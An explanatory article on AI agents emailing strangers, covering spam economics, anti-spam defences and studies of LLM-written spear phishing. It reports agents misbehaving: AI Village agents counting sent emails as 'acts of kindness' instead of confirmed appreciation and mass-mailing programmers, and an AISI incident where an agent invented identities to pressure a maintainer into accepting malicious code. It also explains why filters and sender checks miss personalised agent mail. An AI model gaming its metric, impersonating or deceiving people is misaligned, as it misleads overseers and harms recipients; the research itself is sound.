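# Impersonation and Spam by Autonomous AI Agents, and the Controls on Automated Mass Messaging

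## How an AI agent comes to write to strangers, and what each message costs

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model that plans and acts over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Given a goal and an email account, it can look up strangers, write each of them a personal message and send it, without anyone deciding that a particular message should go to a particular person. These messages range from fraud to thank-you notes. In 2026, programmers, journalists and academics received enough of them that they began publishing them.

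In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, Jay reproduces an ordinary example. Jay makes DB Pro, a program for working with databases. In August 2026, in a thread of more than a thousand comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, Jay mentioned that two users had cancelled a rival product after switching to DB Pro. Later that month, the marketing agent of a company called Organ emailed Jay. It quoted the remark, contrasted it with the 40% discount then showing on DB Pro's website, and asked whether the discount was really helping or was making up for weak distribution. It also said plainly that it was an AI. Jay thought it was a decent sales email, one that a human consultant could have written after finding the comment and studying the site.

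The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and gives it a goal, and the recipient is the person who receives the agent's message. Many operators give an open-ended goal, which names an outcome but not the means, such as "raise money for charity". Spam is unsolicited messages sent in quantity, whether honest or not, so Organ's email was spam if the agent that sent it wrote to many other founders that week, even though it disclosed that it was an AI. Phishing is sending deceptive messages to get recipients to hand over information, money or access, and spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. Impersonation is posing as a real person or organisation, as an invented person, or as a human when the sender is an AI.

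These categories are easier to define than to detect. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) points out that a good phishing email differs from a marketing email only in intention, which makes it hard to stop an AI model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing marketing emails.

### From a goal to a sent message

An agent may email strangers even if its instructions don't mention email. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a message from an agent signing itself Tenner. The agent said it had been given a server, a wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to bring the wallet to $10. Its operator had also told it not to borrow the operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and not to claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked. None of these rules limited whom it could contact. By its own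 account, the agent then set up a mail server and wrote to several people, including Schneier.

A fuller record of the steps comes from the AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives several AI models their own computers, email accounts and a shared goal. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's page for Christmas week, reports that the operator asked the agents to perform as many acts of kindness as possible, counting an act only if the person confirmed that they appreciated it. Within minutes the agents had divided up the work, and Claude Opus 4.5 was to email maintainers of open-source software. By Christmas Day the agents had tallied 157 acts by counting emails sent instead of confirmed appreciation, and had received one confirmed warm reply.

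One of those emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. Willison (2025) recovered the logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. The agent picked Pike as the third recipient of the day and took an email address from the public record of a code change. It typed the address, a subject line and six paragraphs of thanks into the ordinary Gmail page, pressed send, and checked that the count of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59. The log entries recording the address and the sent email are about six minutes apart. Two other well-known programmers had received their emails in the preceding half hour, and the next log entries concern candidates for a fourth.

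An agent that knows less about the recipient has to read about them first. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a research tool that searched the web for each person, usually stopping after two to five sources. It then compiled a profile of the person's work, interests and colleagues for the email-writing model.

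Agents differ most in how they handle replies. In February 2026, an agent emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, about his recent paper on AI consciousness. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* traces the email to a Stanford student, Alexander Yue, who had told the agent to decide for itself what it wanted to do. Shevlin replied, but the agent could not read his reply, perhaps because of an error. Other systems continue the conversation for as long as the target keeps replying.

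Mail-merge programs have inserted names and other details into standard letters since the early days of office computing, and they send ten thousand copies as easily as ten. But a person had to write the letter and compile the list of recipients and their details, and everyone got the same letter apart from those details. An AI agent finds the people and the facts itself, writes a new message to each person, and may answer replies, all without its operator needing to know that any particular recipient exists.

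### Who intends what

A fraudster may use an agent to carry out a deception with less labour. *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam* (Poldrack, 2026) describes an October 2026 email that appeared to come from the bestselling writer David Epstein and praised Poldrack's book. Poldrack replied in earnest and received an answer within about five hours.

A business does not need to deceive anyone to find customers, and Organ's agent deceived no one. Pachal (2026), in *The bots can write. Nobody will talk*, reports that at least five AI agents applied for a single freelance-writing job at a media newsletter, and that each said up front it was not a person. But some commercial senders do deceive people. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, found a public-relations firm pitching stories to journalists through invented staff, some with AI-generated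 faces. What the firm was selling may still have been genuine.

The AI Village had a harmless goal but a careless operator. Its emails disclosed that the sender was an AI, and nobody stood to make money from them. But its agents sent unsolicited emails by the hundred until Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, replied with the single word "Stop". Willison objects to letting agents send unsolicited mail without human review. He argues that a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time, and this objection would apply even if the thank-you notes were better written.

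The deception can also originate with the agent. In July 2026, during hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent invented several online identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, nobody had instructed the agent to deceive; it did so as a by-product of pursuing its task. The conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the filters against misuse and left internet access open, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task had no solution within its intended limits. AISI cannot yet say how far the agent treated the people it was writing to as real. The incident shows that an agent can turn to deception while pursuing a task that does not call for it, but gives little idea of how often this happens.

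These cases can be hard for a recipient to tell apart. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes receiving a polite sales email from a self-declared agent. He could not tell whether a person had used software to contact him or the software had approached him on a person's behalf, or who would take responsibility for the exchange if he answered.

### The sender's sum

Personal attention used to be too expensive to spend on most people. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* divides attacks into scalable ones, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, and targeted ones, which take effort per person and so make sense only against people worth far more than average. In an example from *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), knowing a dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more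 than the information is worth. Both papers concern crime, but the same reasoning applies to sales.

Sending pays when

*r* × *v* > *c*

where *r* is the response rate (the share of messages that bring the result the sender wants), *v* is what one such response is worth to the sender, and *c* is the cost of one message. Dividing *c* by *r* gives the break-even value, the least a response must be worth.

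Heiding and colleagues provide measurements for *c*. When they did the work by hand for four targets, researching each one took an average of 23 minutes 27 seconds and writing the email took 10 minutes 10 seconds. That comes to $19.36 per email at the average US wage they use, $34.55 an hour. Their automated tool did the same job for about four cents in model fees. For either method, they add one cent per email for the internet domains used to send it. The response rates below and the $50 value of a response are assumptions for illustration, as is the assumption that the agent's letter gets half the response rate of the human one.

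| | Template | Person researches and writes | Agent researches and writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per message | $0.01 | $19.37 | $0.05 |
| Response rate (assumed) | 0.05% | 2% | 1% |
| Expected return at $50 per response | $0.025 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Gain or loss per message | +$0.015 | −$18.37 | +$0.45 |
| Break-even value of a response | $20 | about $970 | $5 |

Over ten thousand messages, the template earns $150 and the agent earns $4,500, while the person loses about $184,000 and spends about 5,600 hours. The assumed response rates are generous to all three (one 2008 spam campaign for an online pharmacy made 28 sales from roughly 350 million messages), but the ranking does not depend on their exact values. At $50 a response, the agent earns more than the template once its response rate passes 0.13%. The bottom row matters most for who receives these messages. A letter that must earn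 $970 per response to break even goes to executives and large customers, while one that needs $5 can go to almost anybody.

In 2023, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* projected a similar gap. For 112 recipients, with the attacker's time valued at $100 an hour, it put the break-even value at $13.30 for hand-made personal emails, $1.17 for a template, and $0.34 for personal emails with automated research, assuming these worked as well as the hand-made ones.

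Estimates for the writing alone are lower than five cents. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put it at under a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) at $0.002 to $0.004. But four cents is the running cost of a purpose-built tool following a fixed routine, and it excludes the cost of building the tool. An agent left to find its own way can cost much more. Koebler (2026), in *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, quotes from the email of an agent called Kudzu, whose operator had told it to earn money. It had used $147.17 of computing and earned nothing, and it was now writing to journalists about that. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models make it practical to tailor attacks to individual users, but concede that some of their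 own examples were still too expensive to run widely.

Human time weighs more in the sum than model fees do. When Heiding and colleagues worked out the profits of phishing, they charged even the fully automated email with one minute of a person's time. If 0.6% of clicks led to a payment, their lowest assumption, the automated method then lost $11.20 an hour after paying a US wage. Take that minute away and the same figures give a return of about 44 cents per email against a cost of five. (They took click rates from their own experiment on volunteers and ignored the work of turning a click into money, so their profits are probably too high throughout.)

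Handling replies adds to the cost of each message, especially if a person has to do it. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of AI-run marketplace scams, notes that the scammer still spends tokens, the units in which model use is metered, on every conversation. Suppose 5% of recipients write back. If a model handles each exchange for 20 cents, replies add one cent to the cost of every message sent. If a person has to spend 20 minutes on each exchange, replies add 58 cents, which is more than the 45 cents the agent saves. The table therefore greatly overstates the savings from an agent that can write but cannot hold a conversation.

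The inequality also assumes that the operator wants to make money. The AI Village had no revenue to compare with its costs, and its agents were collecting acts of kindness. A low response rate gives a sender like that no reason to stop.

### The recipients' share

The sender's calculation leaves out the cost to recipients, which is the number of messages times the time each takes to read times the value of that time. Reading ten thousand letters at thirty seconds each takes 83 hours, worth about $2,900 at the same US wage. That is 29 cents a letter, nearly six times what the sender spends. Jay gives no figures but makes the same complaint, that the message was cheap to produce and the founder still had to spend time reading it.

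In the worked example, the sender gains more than the readers lose. At lower response rates, the agent's letters can be profitable for the sender but a loss overall. If each response is worth $50 to the sender, the letters are profitable as long as the response rate is above 0.1%. When the cost includes the readers' time, the rate must be above about 0.7% for the mailing to be worthwhile overall, leaving aside any benefit to the buyers.

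Old-fashioned spam was far down that range. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and brought in about $200 million worldwide for spammers and their merchants, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1. The cost would have been much higher without private spending on filters. If the assumptions above are roughly right, agent-written mail starts with a better response rate, but that rate may fall because recipients are likely to answer fewer letters as mail from many operators piles up, and each operator sees only the response to its own.

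## Before 2023: the defences built against bulk mail

Email began on a small network whose users mostly knew one another, and SMTP, the protocol that still delivers it, did not require senders to prove their identity. The sender's server gives the recipient's server a return address, the recipient's address and the message, which has its own "From" line that the reader sees. Senders could put any address in either place. They did not need the recipient's permission to send a message, and each additional message cost almost nothing.

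### Filters that read the message

A Bayesian filter learns from mail that someone has already sorted. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, counted the words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones. If a word occurs *s* times in *S* spam messages and *h* times in *H* ordinary ones, the filter gives it a spam probability of

*p* = (*s*/*S*) / (*s*/*S* + 2*h*/*H*)

kept between 0.01 and 0.99. Doubling the count from ordinary mail makes the filter slower to condemn a word, because Graham thought losing a real email about ten times worse than receiving a spam. For each new message, the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5. It multiplies the *p* values together, does the same with the 1 − *p* values, and divides the first product by the sum of the two. Graham treated anything above 0.9 as spam.

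In Graham's mail, "promotion" scored 0.99 and "investment" 0.857. If only those two words counted, the message would score

(0.99 × 0.857) / (0.99 × 0.857 + 0.01 × 0.143) ≈ 0.998

and go to the spam folder. Now add "programming" (0.052), "example" (0.034) and "describe" (0.01), three words typical of Graham's ordinary mail. The score drops to about 0.01, and the message reaches the inbox with its promotion intact.

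The filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no real mail, though Graham tested it on one person's inbox. Spammers responded by disguising words. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) cites an estimate of more than 6 × 10²⁰ ways to write "Viagra". Disguises do little against a filter that keeps learning, since a misspelling that occurs only in spam is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Other filters pool users' reports and, when a few people flag a message, remove it from everyone else's inbox. This works only when spammers send much the same message to many people.

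Graham also concluded that a spammer who understood the filter could beat it only by making spam indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, and expected this to cripple spammers, who have to deliver a sales pitch. One spam got through because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and the surname of one of Graham's friends. An agent that reads about a programmer before writing will routinely include such words. Content filters rely on spam resembling other spam and differing from the recipient's own mail, and a personalised message does neither.

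### Blocklists, and what spam earned in spite of them

A blocklist records the internet addresses of machines that have sent spam, so that a receiving server can refuse their mail without reading it. Mailbox providers such as Google and Yahoo also score the reputation of addresses and domains, based on how recipients treated earlier mail from them. Both methods have trouble with new senders. Loder and colleagues point out that a spammer who can get a new identity for free can abandon a listed one, so an open system has to be wary of every new sender, including honest ones.

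For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, a network of computers that criminals had hijacked with malicious software, and checked its machines against a widely used blocklist. Of 40,864 machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list. Most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the rest appeared on it within an hour and a half. But blocklists were also the reason spammers had moved to hijacked machines, which had no previous record of sending spam.

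The researchers also measured what the spam earned. They ran some of the machines that relayed Storm's orders, and changed the links in the outgoing spam to point to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. Over 26 days, Storm's machines tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy emails through these relays. Receiving servers accepted about 24% of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something but got an error at checkout. The attempted purchases totalled $2,731.88. Sending the emails would have cost more than $25,000 at the going rate for hired spam, a little under $80 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners avoided that fee by running the pharmacy campaign themselves. They suggested that profit margins might be thin enough for new defences to hurt the business.

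The researchers also warned against applying their response rate to other campaigns, so it supports only a rough comparison. At one order per 12.4 million messages, an agent sending letters at five cents each would need to earn about $620,000 per order to break even. Agent-written mail therefore needs a response rate thousands of times higher. Part of that increase could come from getting past the filters. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about 7 in every 100,000 of the pharmacy emails into the inbox, Yahoo about 2, and Hotmail none.

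Blocklists and reputation scores rely on bad mail coming from a machine or domain with a bad record or none. The agent that wrote to Rob Pike used an ordinary Gmail account. Receiving servers can't block Gmail without losing mail from a large part of the world, so they depend on Google to spot the sender, and Google can suspend the account. A few hundred polite emails, each worded differently, may not draw enough complaints for Google to suspend it.

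### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Sender authentication is a set of technical checks on whether a message was authorised by the internet domain named as its sender. The checks apply, for example, when a fraudster tries to send mail as a bank.

Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the bank publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of domains. When a server connects to deliver a message, the recipient's server looks up the domain in the return address and checks whether the connecting machine is on that domain's list. The fraudster's machine is not on the bank's list, but he can give a return address at his own domain, pass the check, and still put the bank's address in the "From" line, which is the address the reader sees.

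With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the bank's server computes a short fingerprint of the message and signs it digitally with a secret key. The recipient's server fetches the matching public key from the directory entry of the domain named in the signature, recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signed one. Forwarding usually breaks SPF, but a DKIM signature stays valid as long as nobody alters the signed parts of the message. However, the fraudster can sign with his own domain's key and again put the bank in the "From" line.

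DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes that gap. A message passes only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. The bank also publishes whether it wants failed messages delivered anyway, sent to the spam folder, or rejected. Receiving servers can send reports to the bank about mail that uses its name.

These checks arrived slowly. SPF and DKIM had published specifications by 2007, but John Levine still complained in *Attention Bonds*, a 2008 post on the blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice*, that email had no workable authentication. DMARC's specification came out in 2015, and in 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three.

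If a bank sets up SPF, DKIM and DMARC with a strict policy, a fraudster cannot use its domain. He can still register a similar domain, set up all three for it, and pass. He can also open a free account and enter the bank's name as the display name, which none of the three checks. They rest on the assumption that a dishonest sender must either forge a domain or use one that will soon earn a bad record. A message from a Gmail account passes whether a person or an agent sent it, because it did come from Google's servers.

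### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters, that people find easy and computers are supposed to find hard. Mailbox providers put CAPTCHAs on their sign-up pages to stop programs from opening thousands of free accounts. Some recipients also used them for challenge-response, a method Loder and colleagues describe. The mail system holds a stranger's first message, sends back a puzzle, and delivers the message only if the stranger solves it. It then adds the sender to a list of approved correspondents.

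A CAPTCHA separates people from machines only while machines fail it and human solvers are expensive. By about 2010, commercial services sold human solutions for around a dollar per thousand. Image-recognition models later learned to solve many of the puzzles.

An agent may not need to solve a CAPTCHA if its operator opens the account and then hands it over. The operator passes the test once, and that covers every message the agent later sends from the account. Challenge-response systems would test the agent again each time it wrote to a new recipient, but they never became common, partly because honest senders such as shops and airlines do not answer the puzzles either.

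### The labour of answering replies

Many scams have also been limited by the need for someone to answer the victims, though nobody designed this as a defence. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, uses this limit to explain why scam letters were so crude. In one online collection, 51% of the letters named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries, although "Nigerian scam" was by then a common phrase. Sending a letter costs almost nothing, but handling the replies takes work, and most people who reply to a plausible letter will realise it is a scam before they send any money. A letter that only the most gullible will answer saves the scammer from wasting work on everyone else.

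The break-even calculation for answering replies is the same as for sending messages, but uses the cost of handling a reply instead of the cost of a message. Suppose a victim is worth $1,000 after the cost of the exchange. At the reply costs assumed earlier, breaking even requires about one replier in 88 to pay if a person answers ($11.52 for twenty minutes), and one in 5,000 if a model answers (20 cents). The next table compares two letters, using invented numbers of replies.

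| | Crude letter | Plausible letter |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 10,000 |
| Repliers who would pay | 5 | 20 |
| Profit if a person answers | about $3,900 | about −$95,000 |
| Profit if a model answers | about $5,000 | about $18,000 |

A scammer should send a crude letter if he answers replies by hand and a plausible one if a language model answers them. Herley had already noted that attackers have little reason to hold back when attacks use up no resources. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, apply this point to language models. They argue that the labour of persuading victims had been the main limit on scams, and that one person with a laptop could now run thousands at once. Herley's explanation is still theoretical, because he counted the countries that scam letters name but did not measure which letters make money.

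*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from romance scams, in which workers, many of them trafficked, befriend victims by text for weeks before steering them into fake investments. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled the opening and trust-building stages, largely from scripts. In a separate experiment, 22 volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, a person and a language model posing as a person. They trusted the model more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the person's. These percentages are rough because there were so few volunteers, but they don't suggest that scammers would lose by using a model for the conversation. Senior staff still handle the final stage, taking the money, so the cost per victim does not fall to 20 cents.

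Herley proposed using the model against scammers by giving them plausible targets who will never pay. These decoys would lower the density of real victims, which could have a large effect where that density is already low. In one of his calculations, a tenfold drop cut the number of people successfully attacked by a factor of 3,500. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to engage with scammers who build trust over time, in order to collect data on their methods. Such decoys could waste a lot of a human scammer's time, but each would cost a scammer who also uses a language model only a few cents.

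Herley's limit depends on human effort being expensive, so it still applied to the agent that wrote to Henry Shevlin, because that agent could not read his reply.

### Charging for each message

If spam exists because sending is nearly free, an obvious remedy is to make it cost something. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, began from a complaint, one of them having come back from a short holiday to 241 messages. They did not want friends to pay postage, so they proposed paying in computing time. Before sending message *m* at time *t* to destination *d*, the sender's computer must work out

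*y* = *f*(*h*(*m*, *t*, *d*))

where *h* condenses the message, time and destination into a short number and *f* is a function that is moderately hard to compute but easy to check. Their illustration is ten seconds to compute and a hundredth of a second to check. There must also be no bulk discount, so that a thousand recipients cost about a thousand times as much work as one. Recipients could exempt people they knew, and approved bulk senders could pay a fee to have an authority with a secret shortcut do the computing.

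Adam Back independently invented a similar scheme, Hashcash. The sender builds a string from the recipient's address, the time and a number, and keeps changing the number until a cryptographic hash of the string starts with *n* zero bits. Finding such a string takes 2ⁿ attempts on average, and verifying it takes a single hash (Cook, 2018, *What is proof-of-work?*). With *n* = 20, the sender makes about a million attempts per message.

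Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, found no puzzle difficulty that would stop spammers without burdening everyone else. They calculated from industry estimates that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists.

Laurie and Clayton first assumed that spammers buy their own machines. A machine cost about $1 a day to run, and a spammer would want another $1 a day in profit. Spammers had at times charged as much as 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return, since some advertisers earned $50 or more per sale. At that price, 2,000 emails bring in $2. Limiting a machine to 2,000 emails a day requires each puzzle to take 86,400 / 2,000 = 43 seconds. This limit is 33 times the number of emails the average honest machine sends, but spammers would buy faster machines, perhaps four times as fast,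 which reduces the margin to about 8 times.

They then assumed that spammers hijack a million machines and pay nothing. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day. Keeping spam down to 1% of that would limit spammers to 250 million emails a day, or 250 per hijacked machine, so the puzzle for each email would have to take 346 seconds.

| | Spammer buys machines | Spammer hijacks a million |
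|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Margin over the average honest machine | 8 times | 4 times |
| Honest customers over the daily margin | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest customers over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The last two rows come from one day of records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The hourly figures are worse because spammers' machines run all day, while many people switch on a computer and send their mail in a burst.

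Several replies proposed varying the work required of senders. Debin Liu and L. Jean Camp proposed in 2006 that senders with good reputations should get easier puzzles. Levine objected in *Another try at proof-of-work e-postage* (2006) that hijacked machines would still do the spammers' computing. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring the puzzle only for mail that a filter already suspects. This answers the objection about honest senders, but a personalised letter that gets past the filter would require no puzzle.

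Even a puzzle on every message would do little to stop an agent. At Laurie and Clayton's prices, 43 seconds of computing costs about a twentieth of a cent, which adds 1% to the cost of a five-cent letter. The resulting limit of 2,000 letters a day is more than many agents would want to send. Proof-of-work assumes that a spammer sends vastly more messages than an honest person and earns very little from each, and neither is true of an agent that writes a few hundred good letters a day.

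Loder and colleagues proposed an "attention bond", in which a recipient sets a price and a stranger deposits that amount of real money with a first message. The recipient reads the message and decides whether to keep the money. Only the sender knows beforehand what the message says, so the bond makes the sender decide whether it is worth the recipient's time. They argue that bonds can sometimes do better than a perfect filter, because the filter would block every message the recipient would rather not get, including those that the sender values enough to pay for the recipient's trouble.

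In the previous section's worked example, an agent's letter earns its operator an average of 45 cents. If 95% of recipients kept a 50-cent bond, the operator would lose money on the letters, however well the agent wrote and whatever account it used. An agent with no revenue, such as those in the AI Village, would need an operator willing to pay the bonds on messages it sent as acts of kindness.

Levine objected that bonds would attract fraud, including fake banks and schemes to collect people's deposits by luring them into sending mail. PayPal was then handling about 500,000 payments a day, and he estimated that bonds on even one email in a hundred would require about a thousand times that number. Two dollars might also be a large part of a week's spending money for someone writing from an internet café in Ghana or Nepal. Bonds also need reliable authentication so that money moves between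 the right people, and Levine thought that once this existed, there were more direct ways to deal with spam, such as reputation systems. Those would stop a known spammer, but they would have no record of abuse to use against an agent sending its first messages from a respectable account. Bonds never came into general use.

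## 2023 to 2026: experiments on whether machine-written personal messages deceive people

Researchers began testing in 2023 whether machine-written personal messages deceive the people who read them, but their headline percentages measure different things. Some researchers counted clicks on a link. Others measured how much people trusted a correspondent, whether they did what the correspondent asked, or what people said in a survey they would do with an email. In some studies, nobody received the messages, and other language models graded them. None of these experiments measured how much money people lost.

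### Tests on volunteers

In 2023, Hazell had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 draft spear phishing emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament, using facts from Wikipedia. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* showed that one person could produce individual emails for a whole legislature for a few cents each. Hazell never sent the emails, so the study did not measure how often they would deceive recipients.

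*Devising and Detecting Phishing*, from the same year, did measure clicks among 112 participants. Up to 44% clicked on emails written by GPT-4, and up to 79% clicked on emails that people wrote using psychological techniques.

A year later, Heiding and colleagues tested their automated research-and-writing tool on 101 people. They recruited the volunteers through flyers and mailing lists at universities and offered a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work and expected targeted marketing emails. They did not know that the emails would be phishing or that the researchers would count clicks. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

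| Group | Email | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Real spam, edited until ordinary email programs accepted it | 12% |
| Expert | One email by phishing experts, the same for the whole group | 54% |
| Automated | A different email for each person, researched and written by the tool | 54% |
| Automated with an editor | The same, but a person could correct the research or the text | 56% |

In groups this small, 12% is three people and 54% is thirteen or fourteen. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, so the automated emails clearly beat the generic one. The tie with the experts is much weaker evidence that the two are equally effective, because a trial this small could produce equal results even if one side were really 25 percentage points better.

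The experts also had an easier task, since they wrote a single email inviting students of any subject to join a research project, while the tool looked up each person separately. It found accurate and useful information for 88% of them, little of use for 8%, and the wrong person for 4%. The trial therefore doesn't show how well the experts would have done if they had researched each volunteer too. Human editing made no measurable difference. Editors changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by a word or two, and the gain of two percentage points amounts to less than one person.

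Researchers rely on volunteers because deceiving strangers without their consent is hard to justify. But these volunteers had just joined a university study, so an offer of university research work probably looked more plausible to them than it would have to a stranger, which would make 54% too high an estimate for the general public. Only 60 of the 101 clicked a link or claimed the gift card within a week, so some of the rest may never have read the email, which would make the estimate too low. It is unclear from the trial which effect is larger. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports the same click rates and adds that the sample was too small to compare one language model with another.

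Heiding then worked with the news agency Reuters on a test with 108 older Americans, all unpaid volunteers. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, they received phishing emails from a set of nine written by five chatbots, and about 11% of them, or about twelve people, clicked. Two emails from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude drew clicks, while those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. These clicks are too few to rank the chatbots. None of the nine emails was written by a human, so the test does not show whether the chatbots did better or worse than an ordinary scammer would have.

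Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, write that the emails "compromised" 11% of the participants. The test recorded clicks, and nobody took any money or banking details.

Kim and colleagues (2025) studied web-connected agents that collected people's personal details and wrote posts impersonating them.

### A field trial on university staff

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial on people who had not volunteered. The Technical University of Braunschweig already sent its staff fake phishing emails as compulsory training, and the researchers used one round to email 7,741 employees. For each employee with a public presence online, their system searched the web for the person's email address, summarised the results and wrote an email from an invented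 academic contact. For comparison, a phishing researcher wrote 100 personal emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, machine-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personal, hand-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, machine-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
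| Generic, hand-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives the top figure as 10.0%, which is the share of emails sent.)

In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, staff who got a personal email from the machine clicked a little less than twice as often as staff who also had a public presence online but got a generic email. This is a clear effect, and a better estimate of what personalisation added than the researchers' own conclusion that it almost tripled the click rate. Part of that larger gap comes from who received which email. Staff with no information about them online could not get a personal email, so they made up most of the generic groups, and they clicked less often than the 600 staff in those groups who did have a public presence. Click rates among those 600 ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the email and on how much the web revealed about them, and averaged just under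 6%.

The human-written personal emails did far better than the machine-written ones, although the researcher spent only seven minutes on each. This result is hard to reconcile with the tie in the 2024 trial. One explanation is that the human author in Braunschweig wrote a separate email for each person. Another is that Czybik and colleagues used small models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, because they assumed an attacker who wanted to run the models on his own machines. In a side test on a few consenting people, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than these models did, but the researchers did not measure whether its emails drew more clicks.

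Machines and people did about equally well when neither personalised the message. The two generic emails in Braunschweig had nearly the same click rate. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared machine-written and human-written phishing emails that appeared to come from inside the recipient's organisation, a tactic called lateral phishing, among about 9,000 employees of a large American public university. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), another version of the same paper, calls the two sets of emails "strikingly similar" in effect. So the human advantage in Braunschweig probably came from choosing and using facts about the recipient rather than from better prose.

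Giving the models more facts about a person did not make their emails more effective. The click rate was 12.7% among staff with short profiles, 12.1% among those with medium ones and 6.3% among those with long ones. When Czybik and colleagues compared the profiles with the emails, they found that the models tended to repeat the few facts in a short profile but to paraphrase a long one and lose its details. Staff with long profiles may also be warier in general, since they clicked slightly less on the generic emails too, though that difference could be due to chance.

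Even so, the automated emails cost much less per click. At the US wage that Heiding and colleagues use, seven minutes of a person's time costs about $4, or nearly $17 per click. The automated emails cost about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. The worked example in the first section assumed that an agent's letter would get half the response of a person's. In Braunschweig, the automated emails got a little over two-fifths as many clicks as a person's.

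### Ratings by people and by other models

A survey can test personal details that researchers could not use in a field trial, such as the names of real colleagues. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 180 American workers, who gave their name, workplace, job title and duties, a colleague's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then wrote each worker eight phishing emails. Two mentioned only the workplace, two added the person's name and title, two added the duties, and two added the colleague and the project. The participants knew that every email was simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

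With each added level of personal detail, the odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28%. At that rate, if 20% of people would open the link in the least personal email, about 34% would open it in the most personal one. Ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by only 2.4 points out of 100 per level. Participants who would not click also became less likely to report the email and more likely to just delete it. If people do the same in real inboxes, personalisation will weaken filters that depend on users' reports.

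Participants' comments explain why the effect was modest. They found an email more believable when its details fitted their job, and became suspicious when details were wrong or vague, or when the request would normally arrive some other way. The participants had supplied these details themselves, whereas an agent has to search for them and sometimes finds details about the wrong person.

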